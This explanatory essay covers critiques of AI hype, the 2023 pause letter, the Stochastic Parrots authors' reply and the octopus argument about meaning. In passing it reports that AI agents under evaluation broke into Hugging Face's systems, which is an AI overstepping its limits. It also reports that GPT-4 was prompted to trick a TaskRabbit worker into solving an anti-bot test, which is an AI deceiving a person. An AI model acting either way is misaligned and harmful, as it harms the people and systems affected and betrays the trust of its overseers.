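# AI Hype as a Critique of Claims about Artificial General Intelligence and Extinction Risk

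## What "AI hype" means and who makes the charge

AI hype means public claims about artificial intelligence that go beyond the evidence and benefit those who make or repeat them. Since 2023, a group of AI ethicists and allied scholars has applied the term particularly to predictions that companies will soon build a machine with the general abilities of a person and that such a machine could wipe out humanity. The best-known critics are the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender, and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They argue that these predictions exaggerate what AI systems can do, help the companies that sell them, and draw attention away from harms already occurring. Many of those accused say their warnings are sincere.

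Most of the argument concerns large language models, which compute which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a stretch of text. Developers train a model by running it on enormous collections of text and adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions improve. AI agents and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes an agent as simply a loop in which a program has the model generate text, uses that text to call other software, stores the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

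Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Thais (2024) notes in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that scientists have not agreed on a definition. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, though in arguments about AI it mostly means extinction. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a nickname for a person's own estimate of that risk. *The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone present for their p(doom). According to press reports, the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

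The critics would rather talk about the present harms of AI already in use: discrimination, exploited labour, creative work taken without consent, synthetic media and concentrated power. Bender and Hanna contrast the Senate forum with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. A facial recognition search of 49 million photos had wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to footage of a thief. Three years later, another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Both are Black, as are most people in the known cases of this error.

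### Where hype begins and ends

Scholars define AI hype differently, and Thais has the strictest definition. She counts any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support, whether the exaggeration is accidental or deliberate. By her definition, it is hype for a model's makers to announce that it understands language because it scored well on a multiple-choice test. Applying this definition has the advantage of not requiring anyone to guess at motives. But she accepts as theoretical support only what can be proved from statistics or mathematics, and hardly any statement about the future could meet that standard. The philosopher Placani focuses more on existing products and defines hype as misrepresenting and over-inflating what AI can do and how well it performs. Bender and Hanna define hype in terms of selling, as exaggeration about something people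 are told they must buy or invest in early or else miss out.

The definition at the start of this section combines the demand for evidence with the question of who gains. Under this definition, hype need not be false or intended to deceive, which distinguishes it from some related concepts.

A lie requires a speaker who believes the statement is untrue, and scientific fraud involves fabrication. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, gives the example of Theranos, which claimed to run many medical tests on a single drop of blood. Some writers call that hype, but she thinks it was fraud because the company made up what its technology could do. She contrasts it with a 2016 trial of stem cells in eighteen stroke patients, which was designed to test safety and could not show whether the treatment worked. The *Washington Post* nevertheless reported in a headline that the experiment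 had "stunned" the researchers and helped a patient walk. The study was presumably sound as a safety trial, and it is debatable whether anyone deliberately stated a falsehood, but readers could still easily conclude that the treatment was a cure.

LaCroix and colleagues go further in setting intention aside. They look at words such as "reasoning" and "hallucination", which have a narrow technical sense among researchers and a much richer one for everybody else. In one influential paper they discuss, the researchers left open whether a language model was actually reasoning, but the title says that a certain way of prompting "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues coin the term "glosslighting" for language that evokes the familiar meaning but lets a speaker retreat to the technical one when challenged. The speaker may be entirely sincere, since they focus on the foreseeable effect of such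 language and the rewards that institutions offer for it. This seems a sensible way to study language, but most listeners will still hear "hype" as an accusation of dishonesty, even when it is used without any claim about intention.

A failed forecast was not hype if the forecaster had reasonable grounds at the time and was open about the uncertainty. Intemann points out that all scientific reasoning goes beyond the evidence in some sense, and that investors, patients and governments need predictions. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, said in 2015 that self-driving was almost a solved problem. Taken alone, that might have been a sincere mistake. But Thais recounts that Musk, who had cars to sell, kept promoting Tesla's self-driving abilities for years while repeatedly having to qualify what he had said. Predictions of AGI are harder to discredit in this way, because a promise with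 no date attached has no point at which it clearly fails. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls them "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilisation that stretch into an undefined future, whereas ordinary hype attaches to a particular product and runs in shorter cycles.

Of the concepts related to hype, enthusiasm is the easiest to distinguish from it. Tania Duarte, who founded the British non-profit We and AI to improve public understanding of AI, has worked in start-ups and thinks excitement is useful there. Duarte (2024) argues in *As the AI Bubble Deflates* that promotion becomes a problem when it gives people a harmful picture of how the technology works, or misrepresents data and results.

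Suppose a software company advertises a model that "understands contracts as well as a senior lawyer", and its only evidence is a good score on a multiple-choice law exam. The claim is hype under this definition, even if the whole sales team believes it. If the company had made up the exam score, the claim would be fraud.

Suppose a university researcher says, "Going by the last three years, I'd put it at 60 percent that a model passes this exam by December, but I could easily be wrong." Her forecast is honest even if no model passes by then. But a firm selling exam software would be hyping if it quoted her as predicting that models *will* pass by December, because it would be leaving out her uncertainty and would stand to gain from doing so. The definition includes the words "or repeat" to cover such cases.

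Finally, suppose the head of an AI company says, "What we are building could end the human race." Whether this counts as hype under the definition depends on two questions that people disagree about. One is whether a warning can be hype at all. Intemann uses the word only for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated danger "alarmism". Bender and Hanna reply, in effect, that the statement contains a boast, because a technology that could end the world makes its builders look powerful, even godlike. The other question is how much evidence a warning needs. Intemann says this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. She gives the example of the biologist Patricia Hunt, who found in 1998 that a chemical leaching from plastic cages damaged the eggs of her mice. Hunt warned the public on limited evidence because the same chemical was in baby bottles, and industry representatives called her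 an alarmist. Intemann thinks one might reasonably accept a lower standard of proof where children's health is at stake. People who warn of extinction can reason in the same way, and their opponents can answer that a warning must still meet the lower standard. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether a warning is hype.

### The critics and their institutions

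The critics' common history starts with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which asked whether language models could be too big. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a system that joins up linguistic forms by probability, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper dealt with more tangible matters. It recommended that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs first, document their training data carefully rather than take in everything on the web, and look for research directions other than ever larger models. The fourth listed author, "Shmargaret Shmitchell", is Margaret Mitchell under a thinly disguised name. In slides of the same title for a later talk, Bender (2022) named Mitchell openly, along with three collaborators who do not appear on the published list.

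Gebru and Mitchell led the Ethical AI team at Google, which used language models in its search engine. In *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, Schwab (2021) reported that Google wanted the authors to retract the paper or remove its employees' names, and that Gebru refused. She left in December 2020. She says that Google fired her, but Google insists that she resigned, according to Fortune (2021). Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, told staff that she had shared the paper a day before its deadline although internal review takes two weeks, AI News (2021) reported. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, after accusing her of downloading files from its systems. Dean apologised to staff the same day for how he had handled Gebru's departure, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). The episode helps to explain why these critics put so much weight on who pays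 for research, though it does not bear on whether the paper was right.

Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent organisation that works with communities affected by technology. In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *Timnit Gebru*, she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and complained that researchers neglect basic practices such as keeping test questions out of the training data. She also said that funding should not come from corporations or the military. Hanna, who also worked on Google's Ethical AI team, is DAIR's director of research.

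The criticism of hype itself began more lightheartedly, in an April 2022 group chat where Bender, Hanna, Gebru and Mitchell discussed how to answer claims too long to rebut in a few social media posts. Mitchell suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters talk over bad science fiction films. Some months later Bender found a Google researcher's blog post, about an hour's read, on whether machines can learn how to behave. She and Hanna criticized it in a live video stream. They had planned on one hour but needed three, and then continued with other material. The streams became the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, and Bender and Hanna later wrote *The AI Con*.

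In their book, Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term that lumps together systems for making decisions, sorting images, recommending films, translating speech and generating text. As a result, they argue, people who use a fluent chatbot become more willing to trust the software that decides who gets social benefits. They prefer to speak of "automation" and ask what exactly someone is automating. They approve of some uses, including spell-checkers and image processing that points radiologists to the parts of a scan that need most scrutiny. In their typical case, a company oversells a system, people rely on it, and somebody gets hurt. In 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief citing precedents he had got from ChatGPT; opposing counsel could not find some of them, and the court fined him. The harm and the overselling are fairly easy to document in such cases. They are harder to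 document for predictions about AGI, which the book treats as part of the same con.

Critics trace the pattern back to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, organised by the mathematician John McCarthy and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. LaCroix and colleagues write that McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" the year before as a provocative label to attract attention and money for the event. Bender and Hanna add that he wanted to keep out Norbert Wiener, the founder of the neighbouring field of cybernetics, with whom he did not get on. Ten men were to make "a significant advance" in two months. In Bender and Hanna's telling, the pioneers then courted Cold War defence funders with huge claims and little evidence, much as companies now court investors. This history is good evidence that the field has long had a reason to overpromise, but not that a particular promise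 made today is empty.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Observers often describe the dispute as one between two research communities. People in AI ethics mostly study systems already in use, asking whom the systems misjudge, whose work they take, who profits and who has a say. Many publish at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where both the Stochastic Parrots paper and the paper by LaCroix and colleagues appeared. People in AI safety mostly study how to keep AI systems, especially more capable future ones, from doing things their makers did not intend. They tend to take the possibility of extinction seriously, and many work at the companies that build the largest models.

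The two groups overlap. When a facial recognition system picks out an innocent man, an ethicist may ask why the errors fall so heavily on Black people, and a safety researcher may ask why the system fails outside the conditions of its tests, but they are looking at the same failure. Safety researchers also developed some of the methods that companies use to stop chatbots from producing abuse, and many people worry about both discrimination and catastrophe. Not everyone who complains of hype belongs to the circle around DAIR. Thais wrote from a data science institute and laid much of the blame on researchers themselves, and a project at the University of Oxford has warned that hype about a malevolent superintelligence could distract people from the algorithms around them. "The critics" is a convenient name for people who share a complaint but not every argument for it.

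### Several claims in one word

Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) a "ruse". In the same sentence they say that its scenarios are imaginary, that it fills people with awe at the technology, and that it leaves them too distracted to notice daily harms. Those are different assertions, and each could be wrong on its own. Sorted by subject, the charge of hype contains at least the following:

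- **Machines.** Language models do not understand the text they produce, and people mistake them for minds. Developers overstate what their systems can do. AGI is neither well defined nor near.
- **Evidence.** Those who warn of extinction lack good grounds for it.
- **Motives.** People issue the warnings for profit, or because they hold to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.
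- **Effects.** The warnings work as advertising, and they take attention or resources from present harms.

A company founder may sincerely believe an unsupported prediction, and critics would then be right about the evidence but wrong about the motive. Bender and Hanna partly concede this when they remark that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, although a con normally involves someone who knows the claims are false. Firms can also profit from accurate warnings, as smoke alarm makers do from warnings about fire. A language model might understand nothing and still do serious damage once someone connects it to other software. A groundless warning might not affect how much people care about wrongful arrests, or it might make them more suspicious of AI in general, and only measuring public attention could settle this.

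## The 2023 pause letter and the reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

All of these claims appeared together in March 2023, when a non-profit organisation published an open letter about AI that cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in its first footnote. The paper's authors thought the letter was itself hype and replied within days. Both texts are short, and much of the disagreement is about particular phrases in them.

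### What the letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest language model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all the important developers, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

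Laboratories and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit whether developers followed them. The signatories said they wanted to stop only the race towards ever larger models that behave unpredictably, not AI development in general. They also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and the computing power behind them, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and "provenance and watermarking". Provenance is a record of where a picture or text came from, and a watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise machine-made material.

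The signatories gave most of their reasons as questions. Should people let machines flood their sources of information with propaganda? Should they automate all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, or risk losing control of civilisation? The signatories thought that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come. The body of the letter does not use the word "extinction", although the idea of minds that might "replace us" is similar.

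The letter cites the Stochastic Parrots paper in its first sentence, to support the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". A footnote lists twelve supporting works in alphabetical order, so the paper by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors comes first, directly above the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The list also includes a book by the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, and one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the institute consulted while writing the letter.

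### Dates, signatures and money

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later. The Stochastic Parrots authors say it was published on Tuesday 28 March, and Fortune (2023) covered it on the 29th. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo. Accounts that say it was published on 22 March presumably rely on the date printed on the letter.

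Counts of the signatures vary widely. Fortune reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave a figure of more than 1,800, while the Stochastic Parrots authors wrote of more than 2,000. *Why They're Worried*, a study of the signers by Struckman and Kupiec (2023), gave a total of over 50,000 after less than two months, yet the institute's page showed only 31,810 in August 2026. The most likely explanation is that the larger number included signatures not yet checked, but neither source confirms this.

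Some of the early signatures were fake. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, Vice found that the list included Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that the names of Bill Gates, the rapper Ja Rule and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also appeared near the top. Altman's was especially surprising because he would have been calling on his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, a vice-president of the institute, confirmed to Pirate Wires that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them.

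The Future of Life Institute said that people had maliciously added names before it was ready to publish, that it had since improved its checks, and that the signatories at the top of the list were now all genuine. The institute says that for its open letters it confirms signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration.

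The genuine signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Two heads of AI companies also signed, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other non-profits. The other signatories learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

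Musk attracted the most suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018 on poor terms, and a halt to work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held up OpenAI in particular. His foundation also gave the institute €3,531,696 (about $4.2 million) in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer. Reuters at first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and called it "quite hilarious" that people saw it as a plot to slow down a competitor. The donation is a fair reason to question the institute's independence, but it does not show that Musk had any say in the wording. Bengio and Russell had been consulted on the text, and its demands would also have applied to any laboratory of Musk's above the GPT-4 threshold.

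### The "listed" authors

The reply came on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* attributes the statement to Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major.

They call themselves the "listed" authors because the paper had others. In a note after the references, Bender and colleagues explain that seven people did the work but that an employer required some of them to remove their names. They don't name the employer, which was Google. According to slides by Bender, Google made the demand in late November 2020, although the paper had passed the company's approval process before the team submitted it.

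Mitchell is "listed" only under her pseudonym. The expression was already in use by March 2023. The 2021 note has "remaining listed authors", and DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), a page about an event held on 17 March, has "listed co-authors". The wording reminds readers of the dispute with Google and avoids speaking for the three colleagues whose names no longer appear.

### What they objected to

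In the statement that DAIR (2023) published, the four authors begin by agreeing with a number of the pause letter's recommendations, such as provenance and watermarking, which they say they proposed in 2021. "Proposed" is a slight overstatement, because Bender and colleagues raised watermarking as a question near the end of the 2021 paper. They were discussing automatic captions for deaf people, a use of language models that they did not want to lose, and asked whether developers could build models whose text would carry a watermark and whether any policy could regulate how people use such models.

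The two sides agreed more deeply about model size. "Stochastic Parrots" had urged researchers to look beyond ever larger language models, and the pause letter called for a temporary halt to building larger ones. Bender acknowledged this overlap on Twitter, saying that she and her colleagues had written a paper against the headlong rush. But she added that the risks they described were about people concentrating power, reproducing oppression, and damaging the natural environment and the supply of reliable information, never about AI becoming "too powerful".

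This is why the statement says that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow the good recommendations. It objects mainly to two phrases in the letter, "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence". To be hype, these phrases must go beyond the evidence. "Digital minds" does, because the institute offers neither a source nor an argument for calling a language model a mind. "Human-competitive" is at least testable. The institute supported it with the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, so half of the evidence was a company's account of its own product. Critics had good reason to call that evidence thin in March 2023.

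The four authors describe the imagined risks as the focus of longtermism, which they call a dangerous ideology, and they describe the institute as longtermist. The signatories had written that society has paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, and in a footnote they listed human cloning, alterations to inherited genes, experiments that make germs more dangerous, and eugenics as examples. The four authors object to the word "potentially" because eugenics has done actual harm since the nineteenth century and is still practiced today. Whoever wrote the footnote presumably meant eugenics as something that society was right to stop, but it was a careless example in a letter that people were already accusing of overlooking actual victims.

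Accountability is the more substantial disagreement. According to the four authors, anthropomorphism (describing a machine as if it had a human mind) does harm by leading people to trust the machine's text too readily and to blame the machine for what its builders did. The 2021 paper makes the related point that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person being accountable for it. The pause letter, by contrast, says that nobody, "not even their creators", can understand or reliably control the new systems, which a suspicious reader could take as an excuse prepared in advance.

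The signatories did ask for liability for "AI-caused harm", though they did not specify who should be liable. Bender replied on Twitter that the phrase obscures the people who decide to use a system. The two positions seem closer than they sound, because a company that sells something it cannot control is usually more to blame for the damage. One can therefore accept the signatories' description of the technology and agree with the critics about who is responsible.

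The four authors then ask for regulation that enforces transparency. They say people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model designs. This is more specific than the letter, which lists "transparent" as one of eight adjectives for the systems developers should build. The signatories wanted outside experts to audit developers, but those audits could happen entirely in private. Under the critics' proposal, anyone could check whether a company had trained its model on a particular novelist's books.

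The two groups differ even more over who should have a say. The four authors agree with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make these decisions, but they don't want to leave them to academics either, who they say are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". They give no evidence for this generalisation, which is hard to assess. They want to hear from the people most affected, such as immigrants who face "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. The letter gives no role to any of these groups. Under its plan, laboratories and independent experts would write the safety rules, and developers would work with policymakers on the rest.

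Finally, the four authors reject the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever companies build. They see the race between developers as a series of decisions made for profit, which laws can change. They think the signatories treated the direction of development as fixed and argued only about its speed. This is somewhat unfair, because the signatories also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once everyone can be confident that the effects will be positive, a condition with no time limit. But the six-month pause, which is about speed, got nearly all of the attention.

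### Which present harms the letter left out

According to the statement, the institute's letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI. The four authors list worker exploitation, "massive data theft", the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Bender and her colleagues had also written at length about discrimination in 2021. The table compares these harms with the letter's wording.

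| Present harm | What the pause letter contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Nothing | Biased decisions, abusive output |
| Exploited labour | A question about automating "all the jobs" | The pay and conditions of people who label data and filter abuse |
| Creative work taken without consent | Nothing | Any mention of whose text and art the models learn from |
| Synthetic media | A question about "propaganda and untruth"; a request for provenance and watermarking | Synthetic media that reproduces prejudice |
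| Concentrated power | An objection to "unelected tech leaders" making the decisions | Inequality, and the wealth of the companies |

So the claim that the letter addresses "none" of these harms is wrong as it stands. The four authors quote its request for watermarking, a measure against synthetic media, and agree with its objection to tech leaders. They are right that it doesn't address exploited workers or creative work. The signatories worried about people losing their jobs to machines, which is a separate issue from how companies treat the workers behind the machines. The letter also omits discrimination, which the first paper in the institute's own footnote had covered in detail two years earlier.

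The letter's main request, the pause, also supports the critics' argument because, as the institute explained, it would not have affected systems already on the market. ChatGPT would have stayed online, police would have kept their facial recognition software, and conditions would not have improved for workers who filter abusive text. The letter's longer list of policies would have done more, since regulators, audits and liability can all apply to existing products. But the signatories presented those policies as work to be done "in parallel" with the pause.

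In its answers to critics, dated the same day as the statement, the Future of Life Institute named most of what the letter had left out. It wrote that AI systems "of any capacity" create harms such as discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weaponisation and environmental damage. It said it had supported several efforts against these harms, including the European Union's AI Act and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. It argued that the challenges were "not mutually exclusive", though this does not settle whether attention to one takes attention from the other. The institute had evidently thought about present harms before critics raised them, but it had left several of them out of the letter.

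### The people whose work the institute cited

Other researchers cited in the footnote were divided. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut, had co-written one of the twelve works. Her paper argued that present-day AI could already worsen existential threats, for instance by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do that, she told Reuters. She therefore objected to the letter while taking existential risk seriously, which does not fit the usual picture of two opposed camps. She also thought it "pretty rich" of Musk to sign a warning about untruth after reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter's planned fees for research data had directly affected her laboratory, which studies misinformation.

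Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in California and had also written one of the cited works, stood by the letter. He told Reuters it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating.

Mitchell, by then working at the AI company Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" and that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" in a way that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. On the first point, the institute said that the total computation used in training is a good measure of how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name one. Elsewhere in the same answers, it described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", although a larger model is not necessarily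 more powerful.

Tegmark defended the footnote by saying that a citation means only that the person cited endorses the sentence it is attached to, not the whole letter. By that standard, the footnote should not have cited the Stochastic Parrots paper. Bender and colleagues would agree that language models pose risks to society, but the sentence is about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and they had written that language models do not understand language and succeed only at tasks that they can do by manipulating its form. Bender made the same objection on Twitter, pointing out that the paper was about large language models, not hypothetical systems of that kind. If the institute wanted to show that experts with opposite views of the technology were worried about it, it could have said so openly and the paper would have been a good example.

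### Other critics, and the institute's defence

Bender went through the letter almost line by line in a Twitter thread. Her tone was hostile, but she agreed with some of it. She was glad that the signatories asked about propaganda and untruth, but called their questions about nonhuman minds and the loss of civilisation "unhinged", a word Reuters quoted. She accepted that laboratories were in an out-of-control race, but denied that anyone had built a digital mind or was building one. She thought OpenAI could obviously control ChatGPT, by not offering it to everyone as an easy source of answers. A company does have that control over its product, but the signatories were mostly asking whether developers can predict what a model will do once it is running.

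The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had replied on 29 March, two days before the statement, in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, the effect on labour and safety were all risks, "but not in the way the letter implies". Techdirt reported that Narayanan dismissed the letter's questions about nonhuman minds as "nonsense", although in a tweet he called the same kind of worry valid in the long term. He wrote that he objected to people repeatedly using such worries to divert attention from present harms, among which he counted "very real information security and safety risks". Narayanan thus wanted more attention to safety, but he and Kapoor disagreed with the institute about where the danger came from.

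Altman, whose false signature had caused surprise, did not support the letter. He thought it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), published two months later. The institute had assumed that the heads of laboratories privately wanted a pause and kept going only because their competitors did. Altman's complaint does not settle whether that was true of him, since he could have wanted a pause but disliked this proposal.

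The institute also addressed the word "hype". It wrote that many leading scientists think AGI is achievable, that companies are openly trying to build it, and that no law of nature stands in the way. It added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," but said the implications would be profound if they were right. This argument is more careful than the letter's unqualified claim that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". A forecast is much harder to call hype when its makers admit they are uncertain, and it is a pity that the institute put that admission in a page of answers and not in the text that the newspapers quoted.

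For readers who still thought AGI was hype, the institute gave examples of AI's dangers that did not depend on AGI. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model meant for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. These cases are good evidence that existing systems can do serious harm, which the critics had never denied, but they do not show that anything like a digital mind is on its way.

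### Why people signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, questioned the letter's signatories directly. They emailed the first hundred who had public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

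Almost none of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority also did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but he signed because it was the first public statement in which many industry leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told the interviewers. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons were wrong, but he expected the letter's prominent signatories to give it a public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

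Most signatories wanted to get somebody's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, hoped to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference even though a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and believed they had slowed down. Any slowdown seems doubtful in hindsight. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded in 2025 that the letter had not affected the industry's pace.

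When the students asked what worried them, many signatories raised concerns much like those in the Stochastic Parrots statement. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, who earn a tiny fraction of what Meta pays its average employee and get no psychological support for looking at disturbing material all day. Reiner said that power was becoming concentrated in a very few companies. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want the whole world to use an AI shaped by a young, privileged white man from a top university. Others talked about misinformation, fraud, and people who grow attached to chatbots. Only a few shared the letter's focus on extinction risk. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that nobody should build a powerful AI with even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

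The study was a paper for a university course and was not peer-reviewed. About three quarters of the people the students approached did not contribute, and those with unusual reasons for signing may have been keener to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, when signatories might have wanted to distance themselves from the more dramatic passages. The students also give no figure for their "large majority". Given these limitations, the study cannot show what share of all the signatories feared extinction.

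Even so, it is enough to show that a signature did not reveal a person's views. A signatory might be a longtermist, or might care mainly about moderators in Nairobi. The Stochastic Parrots authors wrote that they were "dismayed" by how many computing professionals had signed, but some of those professionals agreed with them about which harms mattered and disagreed only about whether this letter would help. The list was also poor evidence that experts accepted the letter's claims, and the number of signatures did not prove alarm about digital minds, since it included Vardi, who did not share that alarm.

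## The claim that language models are mistaken for minds

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their coauthors on the Stochastic Parrots paper objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because they think language models have no access to meaning, let alone minds. In their view, people who sense a mind behind a chatbot's replies are supplying it themselves. Many critics add that the mistake is convenient for companies, because if a machine seems to act on its own, its makers can blame it for what they did. Both claims faced a hard test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

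### From linguistic form to imagined minds

A year before "Stochastic Parrots", Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, complained that the success of language models was leading to hype about "understanding" (NLU stands for natural language understanding). Their paper supplies the first half of the argument and "Stochastic Parrots" the second:

1. Developers train a language model on linguistic form, which means the marks or sounds of a language without the things they are about.
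2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. *Climbing towards NLU* defines it as the relation between a linguistic form and communicative intent, which is what a person is trying to get across.
3. A system that has only ever encountered form therefore has no way to learn meaning.
4. People make sense of text by working out what its writer probably had in mind, and they do this even if a machine produced it.
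5. Fluent text therefore leads people to believe in a mind that isn't there.

In her slides, Bender sums up the fourth step as "Coherence is in the eye of the beholder." When two people talk, they both build a shared picture of the world. When a person talks with a chatbot, only the person does this. In slides for a medical audience, Bender adds that babies need interaction to learn a language and that hearing it on television or radio is not enough. This is good evidence about babies but weaker evidence about models, which are trained on far more text than any child will hear and might learn in another way.

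Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. Over time, it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

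Small talk goes well, because the octopus sends back the kind of thing B used to say. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions, and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is. It might still get away with calling the catapult a cool idea, since B has praised A's ideas before, and A would take this as a friend's opinion. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on how to use them. The octopus has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier messages made sense only because A gave them meaning.

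The bear is now the weakest part of the octopus story. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless answers. A current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears because it was trained on much of what people have written about them, whereas the octopus had only the conversation of two islanders. Bender and Koller can reply that an octopus that gave good advice would still not know what a bear is, since they claim that form alone can't yield meaning even in principle. This reply means that no test result could refute the argument, but it also means that the argument can't be used to predict which tasks a model will fail.

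One can also question the definition of meaning. Bender and her co-authors called the meaning that readers find in machine text "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language", a passage that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) criticises. Taken too far, this reasoning could suggest that what human speakers mean also exists only in the audience's interpretation. Philosophers avoid this conclusion by separating semantic meaning, what words mean in a language, from speaker meaning, what somebody wants to convey with them. When a car's navigation device announces "turn left", the words mean *turn left* although the device intends nothing.

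Critics of AI hype have reason to welcome this distinction. They complain that chatbots produce falsehoods and abuse, but meaningless text could be neither false nor abusive. They could also accept the distinction and still deny that chatbots have minds, because words can have a meaning in English even if no mind produced them.

### What researchers find inside the models

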